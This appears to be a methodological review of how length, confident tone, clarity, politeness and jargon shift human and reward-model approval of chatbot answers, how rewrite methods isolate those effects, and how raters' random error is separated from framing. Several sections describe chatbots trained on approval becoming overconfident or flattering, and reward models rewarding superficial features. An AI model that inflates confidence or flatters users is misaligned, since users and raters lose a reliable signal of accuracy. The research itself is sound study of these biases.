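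People seem less inclined to prefer longer answers when they compare two versions directly. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write a longer and a shorter version of the same answer, and three raters judged each of 100 pairs. When there was a clear majority, it favoured the longer version 33.7% of the time. Reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time.

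These two results are compatible, because someone can find a long answer more believable without liking it better. The raters in the second experiment also saw the shorter and longer versions side by side and had to justify their choice in writing, which makes padding easier to notice. But the longer versions were not always pure padding. In one published example about the benefits of exercise, the longer version adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day, so the 33.7% may include some raters who wanted the extra detail.

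Longer answers usually contain more content, unless they were deliberately padded. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that ratings of overall quality rose with length until answers became repetitive.

### Confidence

Hosking and colleagues also tested the effect of tone by instructing five language models to answer some requests assertively and persuasively and others cautiously and uncertainly. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. Hosking and colleagues checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table shows how often the crowdworkers and the researchers found a factual error, excluding refusals.

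| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two columns show opposite trends. Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which contained the most. They may have treated confidence as a sign of accuracy, although in these answers it was, if anything, a sign of inaccuracy. The rates in the right-hand column are less certain than they look, because the 300 answers covered five kinds of instruction and each rate is based on at most 60 answers. Besides differing in tone, the cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

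In a later experiment, *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI explanation of a moral judgment and asked whether it contained a factual or logical error. They had planted an error in most of the explanations. They also varied the tone by changing only the wording, using phrases such as "might" or "without doubt". People reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones.

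People caught the planted errors about 58% of the time on average, so these percentages appear to include explanations with no planted error. Part of the drop may therefore come from people being less willing to criticise a confident text, whether or not it was wrong.

Tone had no detectable effect on how much people agreed with the AI's verdict or trusted the system, but a confident tone made them less likely to report problems. A tester who measured only agreement would have wrongly concluded that confidence didn't affect these people.

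*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied too much on emphatically certain answers in every language it tested. It also found that strong expressions of certainty made up 80% of GPT-4o's certainty and uncertainty markers in Mandarin and 42% in English, while most of its markers in Japanese weakened the claim. A confident phrase therefore conveys less information in a language where the model uses such phrases more often.

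The clearest evidence that the same words can be a reason in one place and framing in another comes from a puzzle task. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* by Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), 210 people read transcripts in which an AI system placed puzzle pieces on someone's instructions. Most could not see the board, so they had to decide from the system's message whether to accept each move. The researchers varied the messages between groups:

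| Message | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, and hedges on some of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, and hedges wherever the AI system was unsure | 60% | 50% |

The last two groups read the same hedge wording. In the first, the researchers, who knew the right piece, hedged only the wrong moves, and people rejected many more wrong moves and only a few more correct ones. In the second, the hedges followed the system's own uncertainty, and people rejected another 7% of the wrong moves but also another 19% of the correct ones, compared with the group that saw only descriptions. The system's uncertainty on these moves identified its mistakes no better than chance, so the second group's hedges didn't help people tell wrong moves from correct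 ones. People had no way of knowing this, and it was sensible to react to a hedge in both groups.

Real systems can't place hedges by looking up the right answer, but they can sometimes do better than this one. Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in their data where the stated confidence matched the model's internal probability for its answer. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who had read the models' ordinary explanations. They were no better at answering the multiple-choice questions themselves, perhaps because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell them which answer is right.

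### Clarity

Clear writing makes an answer easier to use and to check. If an answer sets out a child's weight, the dose per kilogram and the total on separate lines, a parent can easily see if the multiplication is wrong. Clarity here helps the rater respond to other reasons, such as accuracy. It becomes framing when an answer reads so smoothly that raters don't notice something is missing.

Park and colleagues planted three kinds of error in explanations, and the one that read most smoothly, a missing step, was the hardest to detect. People reported an error in 69% of the explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those that contained invented details, but in only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported one in about 16% of the sound explanations. Readers can find a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but they have to work out for themselves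 that a step is missing. People who missed the flaw in an explanation gave it an average trust rating of 3.12 on a seven-point scale, close to the 3.23 for sound explanations. Some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating, in which case they were not wrong to overlook it.

Explanations can also make an answer more appealing without making it more useful. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten logic questions from the American law school admission test, along with an AI assistant that answered five correctly. One group saw only the assistant's answers, and another also saw a short summary of its reasoning. The summaries made people trust the assistant more (3.83 against 3.61 on a five-point scale) and enjoy using it more. But the two groups got almost the same number of questions right (6.11 with the summaries and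 6.18 without), and both believed they had got about eight.

Fernandes and colleagues suspect that people mistook ease of reading for understanding. Consistent with this, people who enjoyed the assistant more tended to overestimate their own scores more, but trust in the assistant showed no such relationship. A third group saw the full reasoning and did worse, scoring 5.46. However, that assistant ran on a different model, and people had to press a button to see its final answer, so the length of the reasoning may not explain the lower score.

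Technical vocabulary shows why the conveyed and leftover effects need to be separated. In a sample of ordinary preference data where only one of two answers contained jargon, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. When a language model added jargon to an answer and kept its content roughly the same, the majority of raters preferred the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time. One explanation is that jargon in ordinary answers often comes with expert detail, which people like enough to put up with the vocabulary. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another, that people notice a feature more when it is the only difference between two answers. The two samples also used different questions and raters.

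Formatting is harder to judge. The reward models in the same study preferred answers laid out as lists 89.5% of the time, and people preferred them about as often. A list could be a good reason to approve of instructions someone has to follow while cooking, but a poor one if it breaks up an argument whose steps depend on each other. A tester could check whether the list helps by asking a separate group to carry out the instructions or look for a planted mistake. If they do no better with the list than without it, its usefulness doesn't explain the preference.

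*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) defines helpfulness and harmlessness as the features that developers want a reward model to learn, and 17 others, including eloquence and positive sentiment, as "spoiler" features that it learns by accident. Eloquent text scored 0.81 points higher than other text after controlling for the other features, while harmless text scored 2.09 points higher. But a language model labelled which texts were eloquent, and some of them were presumably just easier to understand, so part of the 0.81 points may be a reward for clarity, which users need.

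### Politeness

Politeness is a reason to approve an answer when the task calls for it, as in a letter of condolence or comments on a beginner's first poem. But undeserved praise for a question or a piece of work is flattery, and so is agreeing with a user who is wrong.

Rudeness can also stop an answer from achieving its purpose. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) compared styles of chatbot feedback and reported mostly positive or neutral reactions to the polite style. Several people felt judged by the direct style, and some wanted to "rebel" against it. If feedback is supposed to change what people do, a tone that makes them resist it is a defect. These were participants' comments, though, and people who want to rebel against advice may still take it.

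Bharadwaj and colleagues tested flattery with questions that revealed the user's opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. They had a language model make an answer more agreeable to the user, but not excessively so. The majority of human raters preferred the agreeable version about half the time. Language models acting as judges preferred it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

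A rate of 50% may mean that raters were perfectly invariant, not caring about flattery and choosing at random, or that opposite tastes cancelled out, as in the earlier example about confidence. Either would produce the low agreement seen here. In the pairs with a clear majority, all three raters agreed only about a fifth of the time, roughly as often as three coin flips would come up the same. Each rater would have to judge many pairs for us to tell which explanation is right.

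Politeness also overlaps with confidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that speakers hedge from tact as well as doubt, especially when they address someone of higher status. A reviewer who writes "you might have misunderstood this paragraph" may have no doubt. Deleting "might" makes the sentence both more certain and ruder, so either change could explain a drop in approval.

Separating conveyed effects from leftover effects is less useful for politeness than for the other features. Length and confidence matter because of something else, such as extra advice or a better chance of being right, which the tester can hold fixed. But a considerate tone may itself be part of what a grieving user needs from a letter, which leaves nothing else to hold fixed. The tester then has to use the task's stated purpose to decide whether the tone is a reason to approve.

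### When the choice of wording is itself evidence

The split assumes that a tester can change the wording without changing what it conveys. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie explain why this is difficult in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006). Two descriptions are logically equivalent if one is true exactly when the other is. They are information equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. "Half empty" and "half full" are logically equivalent but not information equivalent, because calling a cup half empty suggests that it used to be full. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage.

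It also bears on the lung cancer experiment. In earlier work, McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson found that people are more likely to describe a treatment by how many patients survive when it saves more lives than the alternative. A patient who hears that 90 out of 100 people survive an operation may therefore infer that this is good compared with the usual result. If doctors do choose their words that way, a patient who finds surgery more attractive when told how many people survive is responding to evidence.

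In *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2019) extends this thought to nudges, which steer people by changing how options are presented while leaving them free to choose. He argues that many nudges give people reasons, in reply to critics who object that nudges get around people's reasoning. An employer who enrols new staff in a pension plan unless they opt out is implicitly recommending the plan, and staff who stay in may be taking that advice. We normally think it reasonable to give some weight to a recommendation from someone who is likely to know.

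If Levy is right, a rater who prefers a confident answer may be treating the tone as a recommendation, inferring that the answer is more likely to be correct because the chatbot sounds sure. This would be a conveyed effect, and the rater would have a reason for it. But that reason depends on why the speaker chose those words. Making the pension the default gives staff evidence that it is good for them if the employer chose it because they believe that, but not if they chose it because the provider pays a commission, even though staff see the same form. Similarly, a confident tone is weak evidence that an answer is correct if training selected that tone because raters approve of confidence.

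Training a chatbot on human approval can make its confidence nearly useless as evidence that an answer is right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a chatbot answers 70% of questions correctly, and at first sounds confident in 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. A confident answer is then right 87.5% of the time (0.63 out of 0.72), and a hedged one only 25% of the time (0.07 out of 0.28), so raters have good reason to prefer confident answers. Training rewards that preference until the chatbot sounds confident in 98% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. A confident answer is now right only 71% of the time, barely above the 70% rate for all answers. Raters who haven't noticed the change will go on giving confidence the same credit.

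Levy could reply that misleading advice is still advice, just as a lie is still testimony. That seems right, so the raters need not be irrational. But a developer who trains on their approval has a different concern, which is that it is no longer a fair guide to accuracy.

According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility once others find out they were wrong. A chatbot can often avoid this loss because raters often judge an answer once and never learn whether it was right. Some direct evidence also suggests that training on approval raises confidence. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

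The test should control what raters believe about how the wording was chosen. If the tester tells them that a computer chose the tone at random, tone no longer gives them evidence about the answer's quality, and any remaining preference for confidence has some other cause. If the preference disappears, the raters had been treating tone as evidence, and the tester should then check whether that evidence was reliable.

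### Rankings that subtract length and style

Public rankings of language models have faced the same problem on a large scale. AlpacaEval has a language model judge whether a system's answers to 805 instructions are better than those of a reference system. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, by Yann Dubois and colleagues (2024), reports that the reference system's own win rate was 22.9% when it was told to give brief answers and 64.3% when it was told to give wordy ones.

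To correct for this, they fitted a statistical model that predicts the judge's choices from which system wrote the answer, how hard the instruction is, and how much the two answers differ in length. They then calculated what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. After this correction, the reference system's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The ranking's correlation with one based on human votes also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

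Those human votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. Its operators later introduced a correction of their own, called style control. They had been turning votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, and they added a term for style:

log-odds that A beats B = r(A) − r(B) + β × (style of A − style of B)

Here r is a system's score, and style covers the length of the answer and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases in it. The model estimates a separate weight β for each of these from the votes. The scores then estimate how the systems would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. Length had by far the largest weight. When the operators applied the correction in August 2024, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. In 2025 the site, by then called LMArena, made style-controlled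 scores its default.

Both corrections make it harder for a company to climb a ranking by making its answers longer. But they can also penalize useful content, because they estimate the effect of length from ordinary answers, in which length and content go together. In the sink example, such a correction could deduct all 22 points from the longer answer, although only 4 to 8 of them are due to length itself. A system that writes longer answers because it includes steps other systems leave out would lose credit for those steps. The operators of Chatbot Arena acknowledged that length may be related to quality in ways their model doesn't capture.

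The jargon results suggest that such a correction could even adjust scores in the wrong direction. People slightly favoured jargon in ordinary comparisons, so a style control would deduct points for it. Yet when jargon was the main difference between two answers, people marked it down. The correction would then penalise jargon that their votes had already penalised.

The operators of a ranking could avoid this by estimating its weights from votes on altered answers instead of ordinary votes. They would pad a sample of answers without adding content, measure how much approval the padding gains, and deduct only that amount. They would need to collect extra votes on answers that no system had produced, and make a new estimate whenever visitors' tastes changed.

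## How are altered versions of an output made?

Existing answers rarely differ in only one feature, so comparing their average scores can mislead. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of measuring how a reward model responds to positive sentiment. If the negative texts in the data also have more typos and sloppier formatting, the positive ones will score higher on average even if sentiment doesn't affect the reward model's scores.

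Testers therefore have to make the versions they need. Experts can write them by hand, as they did for contrast sets, but that is slow, and most recent studies use a language model instead.

### Asking for one change

The instruction is usually short. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make a text longer, for example, or more positive, but to "change *nothing* else". The wording defines the feature, so "more helpful" and "more helpful, with additional relevant information" lead to different edits and different measured effects. Reber and colleagues advise testers to read the rewritten texts and reword the instruction until it works. For instance, when a text was a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, so they added an instruction not to.

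The instructions also need checking. In the study of flattery and jargon by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the published instruction for removing structure from an answer is identical to the one for removing flattery. This is probably a mistake in the appendix, but if the study used that instruction, the answers meant to be unstructured may have kept their lists.

Even with a clear instruction, the model rewriting an output also changes things it wasn't asked to change. GPT-4o corrected typos almost every time, whatever the task. In one published sample, the original reply asked a user what "task rabbit" meant. When told to make the reply positive, GPT-4o explained what the service does, and the reward model's score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. A tester comparing these two versions would mistake the value of answering the question for an effect of positive sentiment.

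### Rewriting twice

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) corrects for unintended changes by rewriting the text a second time. Suppose a language model rewrites an untidy, hedged answer to sound confident and also tidies it up. The model then rewrites the confident version to sound hedged again, and the text stays tidy, so both rewrites are tidy.

| Version | Tone | Tidy? | Score |
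|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Hedged | No | 5 |
| Rewrite | Confident | Yes | 7 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Hedged | Yes | 6 |

The confident rewrite scores 7 and the original scores 5, but this 2-point difference includes the benefit of tidying. The other rewrite is also tidy and scores 6, so the 1-point difference between the two rewrites comes from tone alone.

If the original answer is confident, the model makes it hedged and then confident again, and the tester again compares the two rewrites. RATE averages these differences over many answers. It can also average them separately for answers that started out hedged and those that started out confident, because making a hedged answer confident may raise its score by less than making a confident answer hedged lowers it. A developer who worries that training will push hedged answers towards confidence should look at the average for answers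 that started out hedged.

In the "task rabbit" sample, the correction cuts the apparent effect of sentiment by more than half, from 0.031 to 0.014, because both rewrites explain the service. The correction can also reverse an effect. A short answer about why shaking your limbs after a stretch feels good scored 0.113, and a longer rewrite scored 0.127, so length seemed to help. But when GPT-4o shortened the longer version, the result scored 0.138. In this case, the corrected comparison shows length lowering the score.

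The method assumes that the rewriter's unrequested changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. A model that always fixes typos satisfies this, but one that adds bullet points only when asked to sound confident does not. The method also assumes that these changes affect the score by the same amount whatever the value of the feature being tested. Suppose tidying adds 1 point to a hedged answer but 2 points to a confident one. An untidy confident answer would then score 5, the same as the untidy hedged original, so confidence would add nothing to untidy answers. RATE would still give an effect of 1 point, which is correct only for tidy answers. That may be the more useful figure if the chatbot's answers are usually tidy.

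Reber and colleagues prove that RATE has no systematic error when both assumptions hold. They present this as proof that the method can work, but they don't claim that real rewriters always meet the assumptions.

### Testing the correction

Reber and colleagues tested RATE by estimating how starting a film review with a vowel affects its score. The true effect should be zero, but they added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant also removed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. It stayed at −5.6 when the review was rewritten to start with a vowel again. Comparing the original with only the first rewrite would suggest that the opening vowel lowered the score by 2 points. As Reber and colleagues put typos in more of the words, the estimates from unedited reviews and single rewrites moved further from zero, while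 the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

In another test, they treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and measured the effect of length, which should be close to zero. They selected reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. Comparing unedited reviews gave badly wrong estimates. Estimates from single rewrites drifted slightly but stayed near zero, so one rewrite may be enough when the rewriter makes few unrequested changes that affect the score.

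With the correction, RATE estimated much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness on real reward models' scores than a simple comparison of existing texts did. One reward model was designed partly to remove another's bias towards length, and it had reduced that bias less than the simple comparison suggested.

Later results suggest that Reber and colleagues overstated their case in proposing that the length bias reported in reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. When Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE's double rewrites, the reward models they tested still tended to prefer the longer version. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, also found that problems with length persisted in five high-quality reward models.

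### Editing only the relevant phrases

Another approach is to make smaller edits, which leave less to correct afterwards. Jiang and colleagues had a language model first identify the words connected with an attribute and then edit around them. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, developed this idea further. They trained a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another, by proposing behaviours such as answering the question directly before giving context. They check each proposal as follows:

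1. A language model looks for the behaviour in both answers and copies out up to five phrases that express it, each no more than five words long. He and colleagues drop the proposal unless the behaviour is clearly present in the higher-scoring answer and absent or much weaker in the other.
2. An editing model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, working around the copied phrases. Its instructions forbid it to correct mistakes or add facts.
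3. If it can't make the change without altering much else, it returns "null" instead of a rewrite.
4. The reward model scores the edited answers. The proposal passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

Letting the editing model refuse is a good idea, because a model that must always produce a rewrite will sometimes make a change that doesn't suit the text. In the RATE experiments, a neutral question about folding clothes had no clear sentiment to change. After two rewrites, the question was whether the user wanted the clothes "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square".

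He and colleagues tested the quality of the edits on 50 pairs of answers. Two language models rated each edit from 1 to 10 on how well it made the intended change while changing little else. The table gives the average ratings.

| Method | Judge | Adding a behaviour | Removing a behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | GPT-5-mini | 9.38 | 7.97 |
| RewardExplainer | GPT-5-mini | 9.60 | 9.32 |
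| Direct instruction | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.44 | 8.43 |
| RewardExplainer | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.49 | 9.19 |

Most of the improvement is in removing behaviours, probably because a behaviour can be spread throughout an answer. The ratings would be more convincing if they came from people, because both judges are OpenAI models and GPT-5-mini also wrote the edits.

On one reward model, 48% of a trained explainer's proposals passed in both directions, compared with 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for Jiang and colleagues' method. Some of these passes may be luck, because an edit counts as a success however little it moves the score. Even counting those, more than half of the trained explainer's proposals failed, which is a good reason to test even plausible explanations of a score.

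A small edit can still change the substance of an answer. In one example, a user asks why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring answer contains the confusing claim that they "have wings or the ability to fly" but are not naturally capable of flight. To make this answer more direct, the editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose by 2.7 points. Making the higher-scoring answer less direct, by moving its denial to the end of the second sentence, lowered its score by only 1.3 points. The first edit also added a clear, correct statement, so part of its larger effect may be due to accuracy. The second edit is a cleaner test of directness because it left the facts unchanged.

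### What goes wrong in rewriting

Removing hedges can also remove useful caveats. Suppose the painkiller answer says "it is probably around 4 grams, but less if you have liver disease". The word "probably" adds nothing, but the clause about liver disease is a warning that some users need. A rewriter told to sound confident may delete both. If a second rewrite then restores the hedge but not the warning, comparing the two rewrites is still fair because neither has the warning, but both are worse than the original answer.

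The comparison fails if the rewriter adds a warning, such as "ask your doctor first", only when told to hedge. Suppose the warning adds 1.5 points in the example with scores of 7 and 6. Without it, the hedged rewrite would have scored 4.5, so the effect of confidence is 2.5 points, not 1.

A rewriter also can't recover information that an earlier rewrite removed. In another RATE sample, a summary of treatment options for anxiety scored 0.164. GPT-4o made it less helpful by reducing it to "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. When asked to make that helpful again, GPT-4o wrote a request for more details about what the user needed, which scored 0.040. Comparing the two rewrites would suggest that helpfulness slightly lowers the score.

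Some rewrites are unlike anything a chatbot would normally write. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of jargon, a plain sentence about blood pressure and body weight becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". Raters who dislike this may still accept the milder jargon that chatbots use.

Other features can't be separated at all. Making an answer vaguer without shortening it means replacing specific information with general statements, which necessarily removes information. He and colleagues list precise statements of uncertainty among the superficial features that may win undeserved reward. Their example adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" to a forecast of a model's accuracy, although nothing in the question supports that figure. The addition changes the style and also makes a new factual claim. A better instruction won't separate the two in such cases, so the tester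 should report the effect of the whole change without attributing it to style alone.

The rewriter may also have the biases that the tester wants to study. Fein and colleagues found that reward models give higher scores to the styles of particular language models, so a rewriter's own style may raise the score. Double rewriting cancels this effect if it is the same for both versions. But a rewriter that was itself trained on human approval may associate confidence with length and headings, and add both whenever it makes an answer sound confident. The confident version would then differ from the hedged one in length and headings as well as confidence, and a second rewrite would not fix this.

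### Checking the versions

One simple check is to compare the original with the rewrite of the rewrite. Both have the same value of the feature being tested, so a difference in their scores must come from something else. When Reber and colleagues did this with chatbot replies rewritten for sentiment, the scores clearly shifted. But the check can miss changes that depend on the direction of the rewrite. If the rewriter adds headings when it makes a reply confident and removes them when it makes the reply hedged, the original and the final version may score the same even though the headings have distorted the measured effect of confidence.

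A tester can also use placebo rewrites, which change something that should not affect approval, as in the vowel experiment. The placebo should involve about as much editing as the real change, because a rewriter that replaces twenty words has more chances to damage an answer than one that replaces two.

Using several models as rewriters helps separate the effect of a feature from other changes that one model tends to make. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used three models from different providers and produced both versions directly from the original, with one instruction to add the feature and another to remove it. Each version therefore goes through a rewriter once, whereas RATE compares a text rewritten once with a text rewritten twice. The drawback is that a model told to hedge an already hedged answer may return it unchanged, including any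 typos.

People should still read the results, partly because a feature's label may be wrong. For questions about made-up events, Wang and colleagues' automated search flagged that a leading reward model gave higher scores to answers that quoted a named official. Their tests showed that invented details in general also raised the score, so the quotation was probably one case of a wider bias. The same model often gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. A reviewer could easily overlook extra spaces, so software should mark every difference between two versions, including spacing.

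Before the tester collects approval scores, reviewers should check whether the intended feature changed, whether any fact or warning changed with it, and whether someone could plausibly have written the result. Otherwise, the tester could reject only the pairs with inconvenient scores.

### From reward models to human raters

Reber et al. and He et al. built their methods to study reward models, which can score thousands of texts cheaply. GPT-4o rewrote about 25,000 film reviews twice for roughly $60, while Bharadwaj et al. paid $300 for three human judgments on each of 100 pairs. With so few pairs, a few bad rewrites can change the result, so someone should check each pair before human raters see it. Human marks also contain random error, so a tester can't treat the marks for a single pair, such as the 7 and 6 in the example, as exact.

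RATE's assumption that effects add up is also harder to satisfy with approval rates. If 95% of raters already approve the tidy hedged answer, a confident tone can raise approval by at most 5 percentage points, however much raters like it. Asking raters to score answers on a wide scale leaves more room to measure the effect.

Raters can also infer things that neither version states. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, note that calling a country a democracy changes people's beliefs about where it is. They argue that the versions in such experiments must be information equivalent. A confident answer about a painkiller might make raters think the dose came from an official source, even if the two versions differ only in tone. Comparing the texts word by word wouldn't reveal this, but the tester could show each version to a separate group and ask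 where they think the dose came from. If the groups give different answers, the change in tone has also changed what raters believe about the evidence.

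## How is framing told apart from random error?

Suppose a rater approves the confident 4-gram answer on Monday and rejects the hedged version on Thursday. The hedges may have changed the verdict, but people do not always judge the same answer the same way, so the rater might have rejected the confident version on Thursday too. One changed judgment is therefore weak evidence that framing had an effect. To find out how much of the change comes from framing, a tester has to show raters some answers twice unchanged and others in altered versions.

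### How often raters change their minds anyway

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons between two AI answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first marked their choice as "much better" and 59% when they had marked it as "slightly better".

Someone who has an 80% chance of picking their favourite of two answers each time would make the same choice twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) and switch the other 32%. So if a tester changed the tone of an answer between two such sessions and 32% of the choices changed, that would not be evidence of framing.

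How consistently people repeat their own ratings depends on what they judge. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were. When they rated a pair again later, they gave the same overall mark in 16 of 24 cases and were never more than one point off. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) measured self-agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. An Italian and a German annotator scored 0.72 and 0.80 when judging the overall quality of a description, but kappa was as low as 0.04 when they judged whether it left a gap in the context. A tester therefore needs to estimate the error rate from repeats of the particular judgment under study, rather than from another task.

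Changing the response format can also change the result. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people talked to four chatbots and then both rated and ranked them. The highest-rated chatbot was also ranked first in only 68.8% of trials. A tester should therefore use the same response format for every version.

### Comparing disagreement within and across frames

Let p be the probability that a rater approves an answer under one frame, such as a confident tone, and q the probability under another, such as a hedged tone. Assume that each judgment is independent of the others. If the rater judges each version once, the two judgments disagree when the rater approves the first and rejects the second, or the reverse:

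- Disagreement across frames: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

If the rater judges the same version twice, the judgments disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) under the first frame and 2q(1 − q) under the second. The average of these is:

- Average disagreement within frames: p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves p² + q² − 2pq, which is (p − q)². Disagreement across frames therefore exceeds average disagreement within frames by the square of the shift in approval.

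For example, suppose a rater approves the confident 4-gram answer 90% of the time and the hedged one 70% of the time.

| The rater judges | Chance that the two judgments disagree |
|---|---|
| The confident version twice | 18% |
| The hedged version twice | 42% |
| Average for the same version twice | 30% |
| One of each | 34% |

The rater would disagree with themselves almost as often without any change of tone, so the 34% alone would overstate how often tone changes their judgment. The 20-point shift in approval adds only 4 points of disagreement. Because the shift is squared, a 10-point shift would add just 1 point and a 50-point shift would add 25.

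The same reasoning works for graded marks if we replace disagreement with the squared difference between two marks. Suppose a rater's marks average 8 for the confident version and 7 for the hedged one, with a standard deviation of 1.5 for each. The squared difference averages 4.5 for two marks of the same version and 5.5 for marks of different versions. The excess of 1 is the square of the difference between the two versions' average marks.

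This is a simple case of variance decomposition, which divides the variation in a set of marks among its sources. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies it to language models that rate texts, separating variation between items, between wordings of the instruction and between repeated runs. The wordings must all measure the same thing, and someone has to judge whether they do.

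Tests that use language-model judges also need repeated scoring. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 44.7% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated scorings of the same question.

### Mean shifts and excess disagreement

The simplest measure of framing is the mean shift, the difference in approval rate between two versions. It shows the direction of the effect, and random error tends to cancel out. A tester who expects most raters to react the same way should start with it. It also suits the sensitivity half of the test, which predicts the direction.

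Excess disagreement is more useful than a mean shift when raters may react in opposite ways, because their reactions can cancel out in the mean. If confidence raises approval from 70% to 90% for half the raters and lowers it from 90% to 70% for the other half, the mean shift is zero, but each rater's judgments still show a 4-point excess. Subtracting the disagreement within frames also keeps random error from counting as framing.

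The two measures can also be combined, because the average excess across a group equals the square of the mean shift plus the variance of the raters' individual shifts. If the excess is 4 points and the mean shift is 10 points, the mean shift accounts for 1 point of the excess (0.10² = 0.01). The other 3 points are the variance of the individual shifts, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 17 points. Some raters therefore probably react much more strongly than others, and a few may react in the opposite direction.

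Excess disagreement has to come from the same raters judging each version at least twice, because separate groups give only average approval rates.

### How many ratings a tester needs

Detecting a mean shift takes far fewer ratings than detecting the 4-point excess. If the approval rates are 90% and 70%, about 60 ratings of each version, all from different people, give an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the excess with the same reliability takes about 470 raters who each judge both versions twice, or nearly 1,900 ratings. Fewer raters would be enough if each judged several pairs of answers, provided that the framing effect is similar across pairs.

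Small samples make it easy to pass the invariance half of the test, because a tester who finds no significant shift may have collected too few ratings to detect one. It is better to report the range of shifts consistent with the data. A result that rules out any shift above 5 points is much stronger evidence of invariance than one that is consistent with shifts of up to 25 points.

Individual raters are harder to assess. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, which they say adds about 5% to the cost of a typical project. That is enough to spot someone who answers nearly at random, but not to rank raters precisely. A rater who gives the same answer on a repeated item 70% of the time in the long run could easily score from 50% to 90% on 20 repeats.

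Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, helps testers decide how to allocate their ratings. They estimate how much each source adds to the variation in scores, then calculate how reliable different designs would be. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applied it to essay scores. Two human raters and two tasks gave a reliability of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Designs with one human rater needed at least four prompts per task type to reach the target reliability. More judgments of one answer would also reduce random error, but they would not show whether the framing effect occurs with other answers.

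### When raters remember their first judgment

The identity assumes independent judgments, but a rater who remembers an earlier mark may repeat it to look consistent. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, asked participants at the end of a survey to reproduce an answer they had given about 20 minutes and 127 questions earlier. 60% of participants could, but only an estimated 17% did so from memory. Others who succeeded may have still held the same opinion and inferred their earlier answer from it.

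Longer gaps within the survey did not reduce people's memory of their answers, and neither did a one-minute task judging the grammar of sentences. An earlier Dutch study, which Schwarz and colleagues partly replicated, estimated that memory effects disappear after 24 minutes of similar questions or 80 minutes of questions on other topics. It also found that people remember extreme answers better.

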